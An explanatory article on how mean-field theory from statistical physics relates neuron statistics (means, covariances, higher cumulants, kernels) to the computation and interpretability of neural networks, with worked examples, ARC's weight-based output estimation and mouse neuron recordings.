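# How mean-field theory relates the statistics of neurons to the computation of a neural network

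## The basic ideas of mean-field theory and of neural network interpretability

Mean-field theory is a method from statistical physics for systems made of very many interacting parts. Physicists replace the parts' influences on one another with a single average, the mean field, and work out how one part behaves in it. They first did this for magnets, more than a century ago. In an artificial neural network the parts are neurons, and the theory gives the probability distribution of a typical neuron's weights after training.

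Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field, tries to explain how a particular trained network computes its answers. Its practitioners look for specific mechanisms, whereas mean-field theory describes the statistics of populations of neurons. It is an open question whether those statistics can be used to find the mechanisms.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. In the simplest kind the neurons stand in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation:

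h_i(x) = Σ_j w_ij x_j

Here x is the input and i labels the neuron. The neuron applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function, and passes on the result, its activation σ(h_i(x)). The ReLU, a common choice of σ, leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network with one hidden layer of N neurons outputs f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(h_i(x)), where the a_i are a second set of weights. N is the layer's width.

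The nonlinearity lets even two neurons compute a function that no weighted sum of their inputs can. For example, suppose the inputs x_1 and x_2 are each 0 or 1, and two ReLU neurons have pre-activations x_1 − x_2 and x_2 − x_1. The sum of their activations is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they agree. Neither neuron computes this function alone.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) defines a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The task is expressed as a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, such as the average of (f(x) − y)² over the training examples, where y is the correct answer. The usual learning rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon and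 colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight and activation at every step. Networks are still hard to understand because the weights and activations interact in such complex ways.

### The posterior

Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data end with different weights even when both networks perform equally well. A theory of what training produces therefore has to describe a distribution over weights. For one idealised kind of training the exact answer is available. Add two things to gradient descent: weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, and a little random noise. The result is Langevin dynamics. The weights never come to rest under it, but after a long time the probability of finding them at any particular setting θ stops changing, and it equals

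P(θ) ∝ P_0(θ) · exp(−L(θ)/T)

where L is the loss, T is the strength of the noise, and P_0 is a bell curve around zero that comes from the weight decay. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, point out that the formula also has a Bayesian reading. P_0 is then the prior, the distribution of the weights before any data. The exponential is the likelihood, which favours weights that fit the data. Their product is the posterior.

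*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) gives the same result for a network with no hidden layer. As a simple example, take such a network with a single weight w, an input of 1, a correct answer of 1, and a bell-curve prior with variance 1. At T = 0.5, the posterior for w is centred at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.45. At T = 0.02, it is centred at 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.10, because less noise gives the data more weight relative to the prior.

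Practitioners train large networks with stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, so its noise comes from the choice of batch. Bauer and colleagues call Langevin dynamics a "naive approximation" of this, because it replaces the batch noise with noise that has no structure. The formula also holds only once the process has reached equilibrium. In *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025) concede that the weights may drift slowly among the many settings that fit the data, but they find good support for equilibrium in the quantities that matter most, the network's outputs and pre-activations. They also cite several studies in which the formula accurately predicts networks after a reasonable length of training, provided each step is small and uses the whole dataset. The posterior is therefore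 exact for Langevin training at equilibrium, well supported for full-batch training with small steps, and somewhat speculative for the way companies train language models.

### A magnet in its own average field

The posterior describes all the weights at once, and a wide network has far too many of them to handle. Physicists had the same problem with magnets. A simple model of a magnet has N atoms, each with a spin s_i that points up (+1) or down (−1). Every pair of spins interacts with strength J/N, and a pair has slightly lower energy when its spins agree. Heat disrupts this agreement by flipping spins at random.

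Add up the influence of all the others on one spin. It comes to (J/N) Σ_j s_j, which is J times the average spin m. This is the field, and it is the same for every spin. At temperature T a spin in a field g points up with a probability proportional to e^(g/T) and down with a probability proportional to e^(−g/T), so its average value is

(e^(g/T) − e^(−g/T)) / (e^(g/T) + e^(−g/T)) = tanh(g/T)

Now put in g = Jm. The average spin comes out as tanh(Jm/T). But the average spin was m to begin with, so the two must agree:

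m = tanh(bm), with b = J/T

This requirement is called self-consistency, because the spins that respond to a field must together reproduce that same field. Praturu (2026), in *The Many Faces of Mean Field Theory*, derives the same equation for atoms on a lattice with z neighbours each, where b = zJ/T.

One way to solve the equation is to guess a value of m, compute tanh(bm), and feed the result back in. Starting from a slight tilt of 0.1:

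| Round | b = 0.5 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.220 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.853 |
| limit | 0 | 0.859 |

At b = 0.5 the tilt dies away, because tanh(x) is always closer to zero than x is, which leaves m = 0 as the only solution for any b below 1. At b = 1.5 the curve tanh(bm) starts out steeper than the line m and then flattens, so the two cross again at m = 0.859 and, by symmetry, at m = −0.859. Zero is still a solution, but any small deviation from it grows. The new solutions move away from zero gradually as b rises above 1. They are about ±0.17 at b = 1.01 and ±0.50 at b = 1.1. Cooling the magnet past this point makes it magnetic, although the properties of the individual spins do not change.

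### When the method works

In *Mean field sequence*, a series of posts from the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, Dmitry and Lauren reduce the method to two assumptions. The first is that the field determines the probabilities of each part's behaviour, and the second is that the parts add up to the field. They compare this with a bakery and the economy. A slump may close the bakery, but one baker's retirement has no noticeable effect on the economy, even though the economy consists entirely of such businesses.

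The second assumption is usually true by construction. The first can fail, but many weak connections help it hold. In a magnet of 10,000 spins, flipping one spin changes the average by 0.0002. Random flips of independent spins largely cancel, typically shifting the average by about 0.01, so the field is nearly constant. Fluctuations grow large near b = 1. Away from that point, the approximation keeps improving with size, and Praturu shows that it becomes exact for the all-to-all magnet as N goes to infinity.

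The cancellation is poor when each atom has few neighbours. On a square grid, where each atom has four, the mean-field equation gives a temperature of 4J for the onset of magnetism, while Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives about 2.27J. The error arises because mean-field theory treats each spin as its average plus a fluctuation and drops the product of two spins' fluctuations, the term through which neighbours influence each other directly. The equation can also be inaccurate when connections are dense but not weak enough. Praturu discusses magnets with random couplings of typical size 1/√N instead of 1/N. In these magnets, a spin's effect on the others returns to it with a strength that does not vanish as N grows, so the equation needs a correction term.

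More precisely, the first assumption is conditional independence, which means that the parts are independent of one another once the field is given. This is weaker than plain independence. Suppose the magnet at b = 1.5 has settled, but an observer does not know whether it settled up or down. Each spin then averages zero, but the product of any two averages 0.74 (the square of 0.859), so the observer can learn a good deal about all the other spins by seeing one. Once the observer knows which way the magnet settled, seeing one spin gives no further information about the others.

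In a wide network, neurons play the role of spins. Each hidden neuron contributes a small share of the output, and the total output affects every neuron through training. In a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, which is the kind of connectivity the method needs. Simon and colleagues describe the infinite-width limit as one in which it is enough to follow the distribution of the neuron population and ignore what each neuron does. Real networks have finite width, and Dmitry and Lauren acknowledge that the rigorous theorems need widths far beyond any in use. They base their argument on particular phenomena that carry over to finite networks.

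### What interpretability looks for

An approach that ignores what each neuron does may still help explain how a network works, because individual neurons have been less informative than researchers hoped. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several things with no apparent connection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neurons are not the natural units of a network, and that whole layers are too coarse.

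Most researchers prefer to use the feature as their unit of analysis. Roughly, a feature is a function of the input that a layer represents and later layers use, such as "this text is in French". A layer with N neurons has N activations, which define a point in an N-dimensional space, and a feature may correspond to a direction in that space rather than to a single neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require not only that activity along a feature predict the presence of a concept, but also that changing this activity change the network's behaviour accordingly. Beyond this, there is little agreement about what counts as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word for single neurons, directions, entries in a dictionary that a second network learns, and nodes of a circuit.

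A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. The two-neuron network above contains a small circuit, whose output weights combine the features "first input without the second" and "second without the first" into "exactly one of the two".

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in the plane of its activations. When one feature is active, a later neuron that reads along its direction receives 1. Neurons that read along the other two directions receive −½, which a ReLU sets to zero. When two features are active at once, the reading for each drops to ½, so the scheme works only if features are rarely active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated such arrangements, including triangles, in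 small ReLU networks, but cautioned that it was unclear what would generalise to real networks. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron would help represent several features.

Interpretability researchers look for the description of the inside of a network that explains its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues speak of carving the network "at its joints". When they wrote, the most popular method was to train a second, small network to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few active at a time. This method finds many directions that people can interpret, but it loses information. In 2024, researchers put such a reconstruction, with 16 million directions, into OpenAI's GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as one built with a tenth of its training compute. The method also assumes that features are directions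 and are rarely active. According to Barez and colleagues, none of the field's core hypotheses, which include superposition and linear representation, has a rigorous proof yet.

A theory of learning might predict which units to expect instead of assuming them. Sharkey and colleagues judged in early 2025 that existing theories had not done this. Physicists working with Zohar Ringel at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem are among those trying to develop such a theory. In *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025), Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel use scaling arguments, short enough to work through with pen and paper, to predict which patterns the pre-activations will form as a network learns and how much data learning takes. They use these shortcuts because the full mean-field equations often need heavy numerical work, which defeats much of the purpose of having a theory.

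PIRAMID, a team at Principles of Intelligence, wants to turn this physics into a foundation for interpretability. Dmitry and Lauren argue that every interpretation compares a real network with an idealised one that people understand, so interpretability needs good idealisations, which mean-field theory can supply. In announcing the team, Principles of Intelligence also argues for studying aggregate statistics, a level between a trained network's individual weights, which are too irregular to reason about, and its loss, which is too coarse to reveal any mechanism. The team does not assume that neurons, dictionary entries or circuits are the fundamental units, and hopes to arrive at a statistical definition of a feature. As a nearer-term test, it aims to find a statistic, motivated by theory, that predicts a change in what a real network can do.

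## What the means and covariances of neurons determine, and what they leave out

A neuron's pre-activation depends on the input, on which neuron it is, and on the weights from a particular training run. A statistic of neurons averages over one of these and holds the others fixed, and which one it averages over matters even for a single neuron.

### Averages over inputs, neurons and networks

Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, x_1 and x_2, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. If both weights are fixed at 1, the distribution of its pre-activation x_1 + x_2 over inputs has three values, −2, 0 and 2, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. If we instead fix the input at (1, 1) and draw the weights of each network independently from a Gaussian with variance 1, the pre-activation w_1 + w_2 has a Gaussian distribution over networks, with variance 2. So a neuron's pre-activation can be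 exactly Gaussian over networks even when its distribution over inputs is far from Gaussian.

An average over the neurons of one layer also holds the input fixed. In a wide layer with independent random weights, this average agrees with the average over networks because each neuron is effectively another random draw. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so treating the two averages as equal in a trained network relies on the conditional independence that mean-field theory assumes.

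Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the theory of wide random networks almost always fixes the input and varies the weights. To explain one particular network, a researcher has to fix the weights and vary the input. Physicists call the average over inputs at fixed weights quenched and the average over weights annealed.

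Three statistics matter most. Write φ_i(x) = σ(h_i(x)) for the activation of neuron i on input x.

The marginal of a neuron is the probability distribution of its pre-activation or activation, regardless of the values of the other neurons. It can be taken over inputs or over networks. The neuron's weights have a marginal too, but only over networks, because they do not change with the input.

The neuron-by-neuron covariance compares two neurons and averages over inputs:

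C_ij = ⟨φ_i(x) φ_j(x)⟩ − ⟨φ_i(x)⟩⟨φ_j(x)⟩

The kernel compares two inputs and averages over the N neurons of a layer:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′)

A covariance matrix has a row for every neuron, and a large entry means that two neurons tend to rise and fall together. A kernel has a row for every input, and a large entry means that the layer responds similarly to two inputs.

### What a kernel leaves open

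The kernel and the covariance matrix can both be computed from a layer's activations. Let Φ be the P × N matrix of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The kernel is ΦΦᵀ/N. The product in the other order, M = ΦᵀΦ/P, contains the averages ⟨φ_i φ_j⟩ over the inputs. M is the covariance matrix before the means are subtracted, so the two are equal when every neuron has mean zero.

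The kernel and M have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a constant factor. (An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.) To see this, suppose that v is an eigenvector of ΦᵀΦ, so that ΦᵀΦv = λv with λ not zero. Multiply both sides by Φ:

ΦΦᵀ(Φv) = λ(Φv)

So Φv is an eigenvector of ΦΦᵀ with the same λ, and the same argument works in the other direction. With the factors restored, K/P and M/N share their non-zero eigenvalues. For the four possible inputs (±1, ±1) and two neurons with activations x_1 and x_2, M/N has eigenvalues ½ and ½, and K/P has ½, ½, 0 and 0. Either matrix determines how many independent patterns of activity the layer has and how strong each one is.

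The kernel does not determine which neuron does what. Rotating the activations, which replaces Φ by ΦR for some rotation matrix R, leaves the kernel unchanged, because RRᵀ is the identity and so ΦR(ΦR)ᵀ = ΦΦᵀ. Conversely, if two layers of the same width have the same kernel on a set of inputs, their activations on those inputs differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of shuffling the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way, which leaves the inner product of any two images unchanged. A theory that depends on the images only through these inner products gives the same results before and after the shuffle, although a person would no longer recognise anything in the images.

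Two versions of a two-neuron layer can have the same kernel and covariances but different marginals. In the first version, each neuron carries one feature, so the activations are x_1 and x_2. In the second, this pair is rotated by 45 degrees, so the activations are (x_1 + x_2)/√2 and (x_1 − x_2)/√2. The kernel is ½(x_1x_1′ + x_2x_2′) in both. The covariances over inputs also agree, since every neuron has variance 1 and the two neurons in each version are uncorrelated. The marginals differ because a neuron that carries one feature is always +1 or −1, while a neuron in the rotated pair is 0 half the time and ±√2 otherwise.

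Covariances reveal somewhat more about the features when their strengths are unequal. Doubling the first feature gives the unrotated pair variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance. After the rotation, both variances are 2.5 and the covariance is 1.5. The eigenvectors of this second covariance matrix lie along the original features, but only because the features were uncorrelated and one was stronger than the other. With equal strengths, every direction is an eigenvector, so methods for finding features need other information to identify them.

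The next layer begins with a weighted sum of the activations, so a suitable change in its weights cancels any rotation of them. A kernel can therefore determine what that layer can compute without identifying any neuron's role. But there are no weights between a neuron's pre-activation and its nonlinearity, so a rotation of the pre-activations cannot be cancelled before the nonlinearity is applied.

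### Passing means and covariances through a network

If we know the weights, we can estimate the means and covariances of the neurons in every layer over inputs without running any inputs through the network. We start with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the inputs and repeat three steps for each layer.

1. Apply the weights W. The pre-activations have mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. This is exact for any distribution of inputs.
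2. Find the mean and variance of each activation. These depend on the whole distribution of the pre-activation, so assume that it is Gaussian. For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation has mean zero and variance v, the mean activation is √(v/2π), or about 0.40√v, and the variance of the activation is about 0.34v.
3. Find the covariance of each pair of activations. To a good approximation, it is the covariance of the two pre-activations times the average slope of the nonlinearity at each neuron. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so at mean zero its average slope is ½.

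The results become the μ and Σ of the next layer. At the output, only the first step is needed.

*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) gives an exact formula for the covariance between two neurons as a series in powers of their pre-activation covariance. The approximation in step 3 is the first term of this series, so it is accurate when the pre-activation covariance is small. For two ReLU neurons with pre-activation variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.1, the first term gives 0.0250 and the exact answer is 0.0258. The first term is inaccurate for a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself), where it gives 0.25 instead of 0.34. This error does not shrink as the network gets wider, so step 2 computes variances separately.

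### Uncorrelated neurons that compute a product

The Gaussian assumption can miss everything of interest in a very small network. Take the same two random inputs, and let the pre-activations be

h_1 = x_1 + x_2 and h_2 = x_1 − x_2

If the nonlinearity is the absolute value and the output is |h_1| − |h_2|, the network computes 2·x_1·x_2. When the inputs agree, h_1 is ±2 and h_2 is 0, so the output is 2. When they differ, h_1 is 0 and h_2 is ±2, so the output is −2.

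These pre-activations are the rotated pair from the earlier example, up to a scale factor. If we took the absolute values of the unrotated pair and subtracted them in the same way, the output would be |x_1| − |x_2|, which is always zero. So two layers can have the same covariances between their pre-activations even though one computes a product and the other always outputs zero.

Over inputs, h_1 and h_2 both have mean 0 and variance 2. Their covariance is ⟨x_1² − x_2²⟩ = 1 − 1 = 0. They are nevertheless strongly dependent, because exactly one of them is zero on every input. The output variance shows how much this matters:

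| What the calculation assumes about h_1 and h_2 | Output variance |
|---|---|
| Their actual joint distribution | 4 |
| Their true marginals, with the neurons independent | 2 |
| A Gaussian with the same means and covariances | 1.45 |

The first value follows directly from the output always being 2 or −2. For the second, each activation is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and the variances of two independent activations add up to 2. The actual activations have a covariance of −1, because one is 2 exactly when the other is 0, so subtracting them adds another 2 to the variance. For the third, the absolute value of a Gaussian with mean zero and variance v has variance v(1 − 2/π). This is about 0.73 when v = 2, and two such variances add up to about 1.45.

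Ignoring the dependence lowers the calculated result from 4 to 2, and using the wrong marginals lowers it by another 0.55. The mean output is 0 under all three assumptions, so checking only the mean would not reveal either error.

The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order cumulants are its covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order describe what these leave out. They are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one. In this network, the third-order cumulants of h_1 and h_2 are also zero, by symmetry. The dependence between h_1 and h_2 first appears at fourth order, in the average of h_1²h_2², which is 0 here but would be 4 for two independent neurons with the same variances.

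### Covariances within each class

Means and covariances are much more informative when computed separately for each correct answer. Inputs with x_1x_2 = 1 form one class, and those with x_1x_2 = −1 form the other. In the first class, x_1 and x_2 have covariance +1, so h_1 has variance 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and h_2 has variance 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In the second class, the covariance is −1, so h_1 has variance 0 and h_2 has variance 4. The covariance over all inputs is zero only because the covariances of the two classes cancel.

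Applying the Gaussian calculation to each class separately gives a mean output of +1.60 for the first class and −1.60 for the second, with a variance of 1.45 within each. The spread between the classes adds 1.60², or about 2.55, which brings the total variance to the correct value of 4. The sign of the output is also always right. But the true output is exactly ±2, with no variance within a class. If the targets are ±2, the Gaussian calculation gives a mean squared error of 1.62, while the network's actual error is zero.

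Fischer and colleagues built a general account of classification on this idea. When the loss is the squared error, its average over the data depends only on the mean and variance of the output within each class:

loss = Σ_t p(t) [variance in class t + (mean in class t − t)²]

Here t is the numerical label of a class and p(t) is the share of inputs in that class. Training therefore pushes the mean output for each class towards its label and shrinks the spread around that mean. Non-Gaussian statistics in earlier layers can affect the loss only by changing these output means and spreads.

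Fischer and colleagues' first task is a noisy form of the product problem. The inputs form four round clouds centred at (±0.5, ±0.5), each with variance 0.05, and an input's label depends on whether the two coordinates of its cloud's centre have the same sign. The best possible accuracy is 97.5%, and trained ReLU networks averaged 97.0%. They passed the mean and covariance of each cloud through the weights of 50 random and 50 trained networks and compared the predicted distribution of outputs with the actual one. The errors were small, though they grew mildly with depth and were somewhat larger in the trained networks.

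They also trained networks on statistics alone, with no individual inputs. In one version, which they call covariance coding, the two classes had the same mean, the same variances of 0.3, and covariances of +0.25 and −0.25. The weights can turn this difference in covariance into a difference in variance. For example, x_1 + x_2 has variance 1.1 in the first class and 0.1 in the second. With the activation function z + z²/2, a neuron's mean activation includes half the variance of z, so the nonlinearity turns the difference in variance into a difference in means. Networks trained this way reached at least 91% accuracy.

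An alternative version, mean coding, supplied the means of all four clouds separately and led to different weights. When Fischer and colleagues switched a trained network from covariance coding to mean coding, its weights began to change about as fast as at the start of training. Networks switched from mean coding to ordinary examples hardly changed. The covariances within classes are enough to solve the task, but ordinary training tends to produce a solution that uses the finer information about the clouds.

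A method that sorts inputs by class needs to know the relevant classes, which the labels provide in a classification task. For an unknown computation in the middle of a network, we don't know beforehand how to sort the inputs, and sorting them the wrong way may average out the signal, as happened with x_1·x_2.

### Higher orders in the first layer

Real images are a harder test of a description that uses only means and covariances. Fischer and colleagues trained networks in the usual way on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of the ten handwritten digits, and reached about 94% accuracy. They then replaced the images of each digit with random Gaussian samples that had the same mean and covariance, trained new networks on those samples, and tested them on real digits. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points. When they trained the weights without samples, using the Gaussian calculation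 in every layer, accuracy fell by another 0.9 points.

Most of the loss therefore comes from simplifying the images, and rather little from simplifying what happens inside the network. The central limit theorem helps explain this. A pre-activation is a sum over many neurons, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is close to Gaussian. With N neurons in the previous layer, the third-order cumulants of the pre-activations shrink roughly as 1/√N and the fourth-order ones as 1/N. Fischer and colleagues derive that this remains true after training if weights stay at a typical size of 1/√N, neurons are only weakly correlated, and the weight vectors of different neurons in the next layer pick out nearly uncorrelated parts of the activity.

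The first layer is different because it receives the raw data, whose higher-order cumulants may be large. Its nonlinearity can convert these cumulants into means and covariances, which later layers process. The number of inputs also matters, since a sum over only a few need not be close to Gaussian. This cannot fully explain the difference on MNIST, where the first layer receives 784 pixels and later layers receive input from only 100 neurons. But neighbouring pixels depend strongly on one another, so their sums presumably approach a Gaussian more slowly than sums of independent pixels would.

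Fischer and colleagues constructed two classes of inputs with identical means and covariances but opposite third-order cumulants. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers classified about 96% of the inputs correctly, while a network trained on means and covariances alone did no better than chance. Including third-order cumulants in only the first layer of the calculation raised the accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary networks.

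The last dataset, CIFAR-10, consists of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. Weights trained on class means and covariances reached 37.6% accuracy, slightly better than the 34.8% for weights trained on the photographs. One possible reason is that the statistics came from the full training set, while ordinary training estimated them from 100 images at a time. Both accuracies are poor, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, do far better. This weakens the result's support for the two-cumulant description, because agreement with a fully connected network that hardly solves the task is little evidence of what a good solution requires.

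### Estimating what a network does from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, wants to estimate how a network behaves on average without testing it on examples. A network might do something dangerous too rarely for tests to catch, but a calculation from its weights could in principle reveal that possibility. Wu and colleagues at ARC studied the simplest case, networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The task is to estimate each output's average over all inputs for a particular set of weights.

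Their mean propagation tracks the mean of every neuron and the average variance in the layer. Covariance propagation follows the three steps described earlier. Further versions add third- and fourth-order cumulants. With a fixed number of layers of width n, the squared error of a version that goes up to order K shrinks as 1/nᴷ. The researchers proved this rate for polynomial activation functions and confirmed it in experiments with ReLU networks. When they removed the separate treatment of variances and some related corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width.

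One can instead run random inputs through the network and average the outputs, with a squared error that shrinks as one over the number of inputs. Covariance propagation takes about as much computation as running n inputs, up to constant factors, and its error is comparable to that of averaging over n² inputs. Mean propagation takes even less computation. A version that tracks the variance of every neuron takes about 2.7 million arithmetic operations for eight layers of 256 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *algorithm ideas*, compared with about 1 million to run a single input.

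At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. The advantage was greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last nonlinearity so that the average output became the probability of crossing a high threshold. Sampling with N inputs is worse than guessing zero once this probability falls below 1/N. With similar compute, a calculation up to third order had a relative error below 30% even for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N.

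The calculation does less well in deep networks. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling at width 256, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as the depth to the power K. In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve on these methods, conceding that they "break down as the depth grows". The first scored phase used networks with 32 layers, and a participant's survey of that phase, *A technique census of Phase 1*, lists the propagation of moments and cumulants as "closed as a competitor".

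Another contestant, Henry (2026), investigated why in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*. He gave covariance propagation the true means and covariances entering the last layer, so it had to calculate only one layer. The squared error was about 1.2 millionths, slightly below that of his own sampling method. When the calculation ran through all 32 layers, the error was 52 times larger. Correcting only the means after every layer removed nearly all of the extra error, while correcting only the covariances increased the error, because errors in the covariances had partly cancelled errors in the means. A correction fitted to the accumulated errors reduced the error by a factor of about eight, but sampling still did better. The write-up has not been peer reviewed, and an AI system wrote the code and drafted the text. If it is right, the means and covariances in a deep random network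 contain enough information to predict the next layer's means, and the difficulty is keeping small errors from building up.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* warns that particular higher-order deviations from a Gaussian can become much more important after training, and that an algorithm would need some guidance about which ones to track. In the product network, for example, the weights are arranged so that the output depends on one fourth-order relation between h_1 and h_2. Independent random weights in a wide layer would be very unlikely to single out such a relation. Wu and colleagues did train a small network to imitate a random one, using gradient descent on their estimates. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees no longer hold once the weights have changed.

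### Recorded neurons in the brain

Biological neurons provide a test on networks that nobody designed. *Extended mean-field theories for networks of real neurons* (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025) analyses recordings from the retina and from several regions of the mouse brain, in populations of about 60 to 1,500 neurons. In each short time interval, a neuron counts as +1 if it fires and −1 if it is silent. The averages are over time, with the network fixed, so they resemble averages over inputs in an artificial network.

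Their simplest model matches the mean and variance of the summed activity of all the neurons and is otherwise as random as possible. This turns out to be the magnet in its own average field, with an added constant push u from outside. The average activity m and the variance χ of the sum, divided by the number of neurons, satisfy

m = tanh(u + bm) and χ = (1 − m²) / (1 − b(1 − m²))

A longer paper, *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025), derives an upper limit on χ from these equations. A stronger coupling b makes the neurons fluctuate together more. But the outside push must weaken as b grows to keep the average activity at its observed value, and χ reaches its maximum when the push is zero. For example, neurons that fire in 5% of the intervals have m = −0.9. Their χ would be 0.19 if they were independent,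 and the limit is 0.28. In the recorded populations, χ consistently exceeded the limit for their level of activity.

A model with the right mean and variance still exists, because a finite population does not obey the mean-field equations exactly. Di Carlo and colleagues found it by solving the model without the approximation. Its parameters lie next to an abrupt transition, where a state of low activity and a state of high activity are almost equally favourable. The model switches between these states, so the distribution of its summed activity has two peaks, whereas the recorded distribution does not. The model therefore behaves quite unlike the real population, even though it matches the mean and variance.

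They next gave each neuron its own mean activity and matched the variance of a weighted sum of the activity instead of the unweighted total. With random weights, the mean-field equations worked, but the model was barely better than one with independent neurons. When they chose the weights to capture the strongest correlations, the two competing states reappeared.

The version that succeeded matches the mean of every neuron and the entire distribution of one such weighted sum. It is equivalent to a single field that acts on all the neurons and can have any distribution, not just a Gaussian one. Di Carlo and colleagues applied it to 1,416 neurons in the mouse hippocampus, using the weighted sum whose variance was largest relative to what it would be if the neurons were independent. A simulation of the fitted model approximately reproduced the average activity of each neuron and the recorded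 distribution of the weighted sum, without a false second peak.

This is a limited success, since the model was built to match those quantities. The simulation tests whether the mean-field equations give the right parameters, which they did not for the simpler models. One weighted sum also accounts for only a small part of the structure in the recordings. Fixing its distribution lowers the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the activity is, by about 5% compared with independent neurons. Roughly 200 other weighted sums would each lower it by more than the entropy of one average neuron, but Di Carlo and colleagues have not yet extended the theory to the distribution of several sums at once.

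## How the distribution of a single neuron follows from the whole network

The previous section computed statistics from existing weights or recordings. Mean-field theory can also predict such statistics, because it gives the distribution of the weights that training will produce. The derivation is short for a network with one hidden layer. We remove one neuron, work out how its posterior depends on all the others, and then require that the neurons together reproduce the output assumed at the start.

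### Two ways to make a network wide

Write the output of the network as

f(x) = ε Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x)

where w_i·x is the pre-activation of neuron i, and ε is a fixed number that depends only on the width N. The prior for each a_i, and for each component of w_i, is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. What happens in a very wide network depends on how fast ε shrinks as N grows.

A sum of N independent terms with random signs is typically about √N in size. The standard scaling sets ε = 1/√N, so an untrained network's outputs stay moderate in size at any width. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* traces research on this limit to Radford Neal's 1994 work on networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. By the central limit theorem, the outputs of such a network on any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution over random weights. Mathematicians call a random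 function with this property a Gaussian process.

The mean-field scaling sets ε = 1/N, so the output is the average of a·σ(w·x) over the neurons. Before training, the terms nearly cancel, so with 10,000 neurons the typical output is only about 0.01. The neurons have to change together to make it larger. Simon and colleagues trace the idea to 2018 papers by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Chizat and Bach; and Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden. These papers studied gradient descent, and in their limit the neurons behave like a cloud of particles moving in a field they jointly produce.

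The noise strength T must also depend on the width N. The penalty for moving N neurons away from their prior grows with N. If T stayed fixed under the mean-field scaling, the benefit of fitting the data would not grow with this penalty, and the output of a very wide network would stay at zero. The mean-field limit therefore uses T = κ/N, where κ is a constant, while the standard limit keeps T = κ.

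The network's effective output weight is εa_i. Under the prior, its typical size is 1/√N in the standard scaling and 1/N in the mean-field scaling. In *generalization and infinite width*, Dmitry Vaintrob (the Dmitry of Dmitry and Lauren) therefore describes the standard limit as weakly regularised and the mean-field limit as strongly regularised. Regularisation here means keeping the weights close to zero.

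In lecture notes on gradient descent, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023) set out three requirements for a good scaling. The pre-activations should start at a moderate size, and the predictions and features should both change at rates that do not vanish as width grows. The standard scaling meets the requirements for pre-activations and predictions but not the one for features.

### Removing one neuron

Take the loss to be half the average of (y − f)² over the training inputs, and write ⟨ ⟩ for this average. Now remove one neuron from the network. The others leave an error of Δ(x) = y(x) − f(x). Putting the neuron back adds εc(x) to the output, where c(x) = a·σ(w·x), so the loss becomes

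½⟨(Δ − εc)²⟩ = ½⟨Δ²⟩ − ε⟨Δc⟩ + ½ε²⟨c²⟩

The first term does not involve the neuron. The posterior is the prior times exp(−loss/T), so the other two terms multiply the neuron's prior by

exp( (ε/T)⟨Δc⟩ − (ε²/2T)⟨c²⟩ )

The first part of the exponent measures how well the neuron's contribution matches the error left by the other neurons. The second part is the neuron's effect on itself, which arises because its contribution reduces that error. Physicists call this reasoning the cavity method, after the hole that the removed part leaves.

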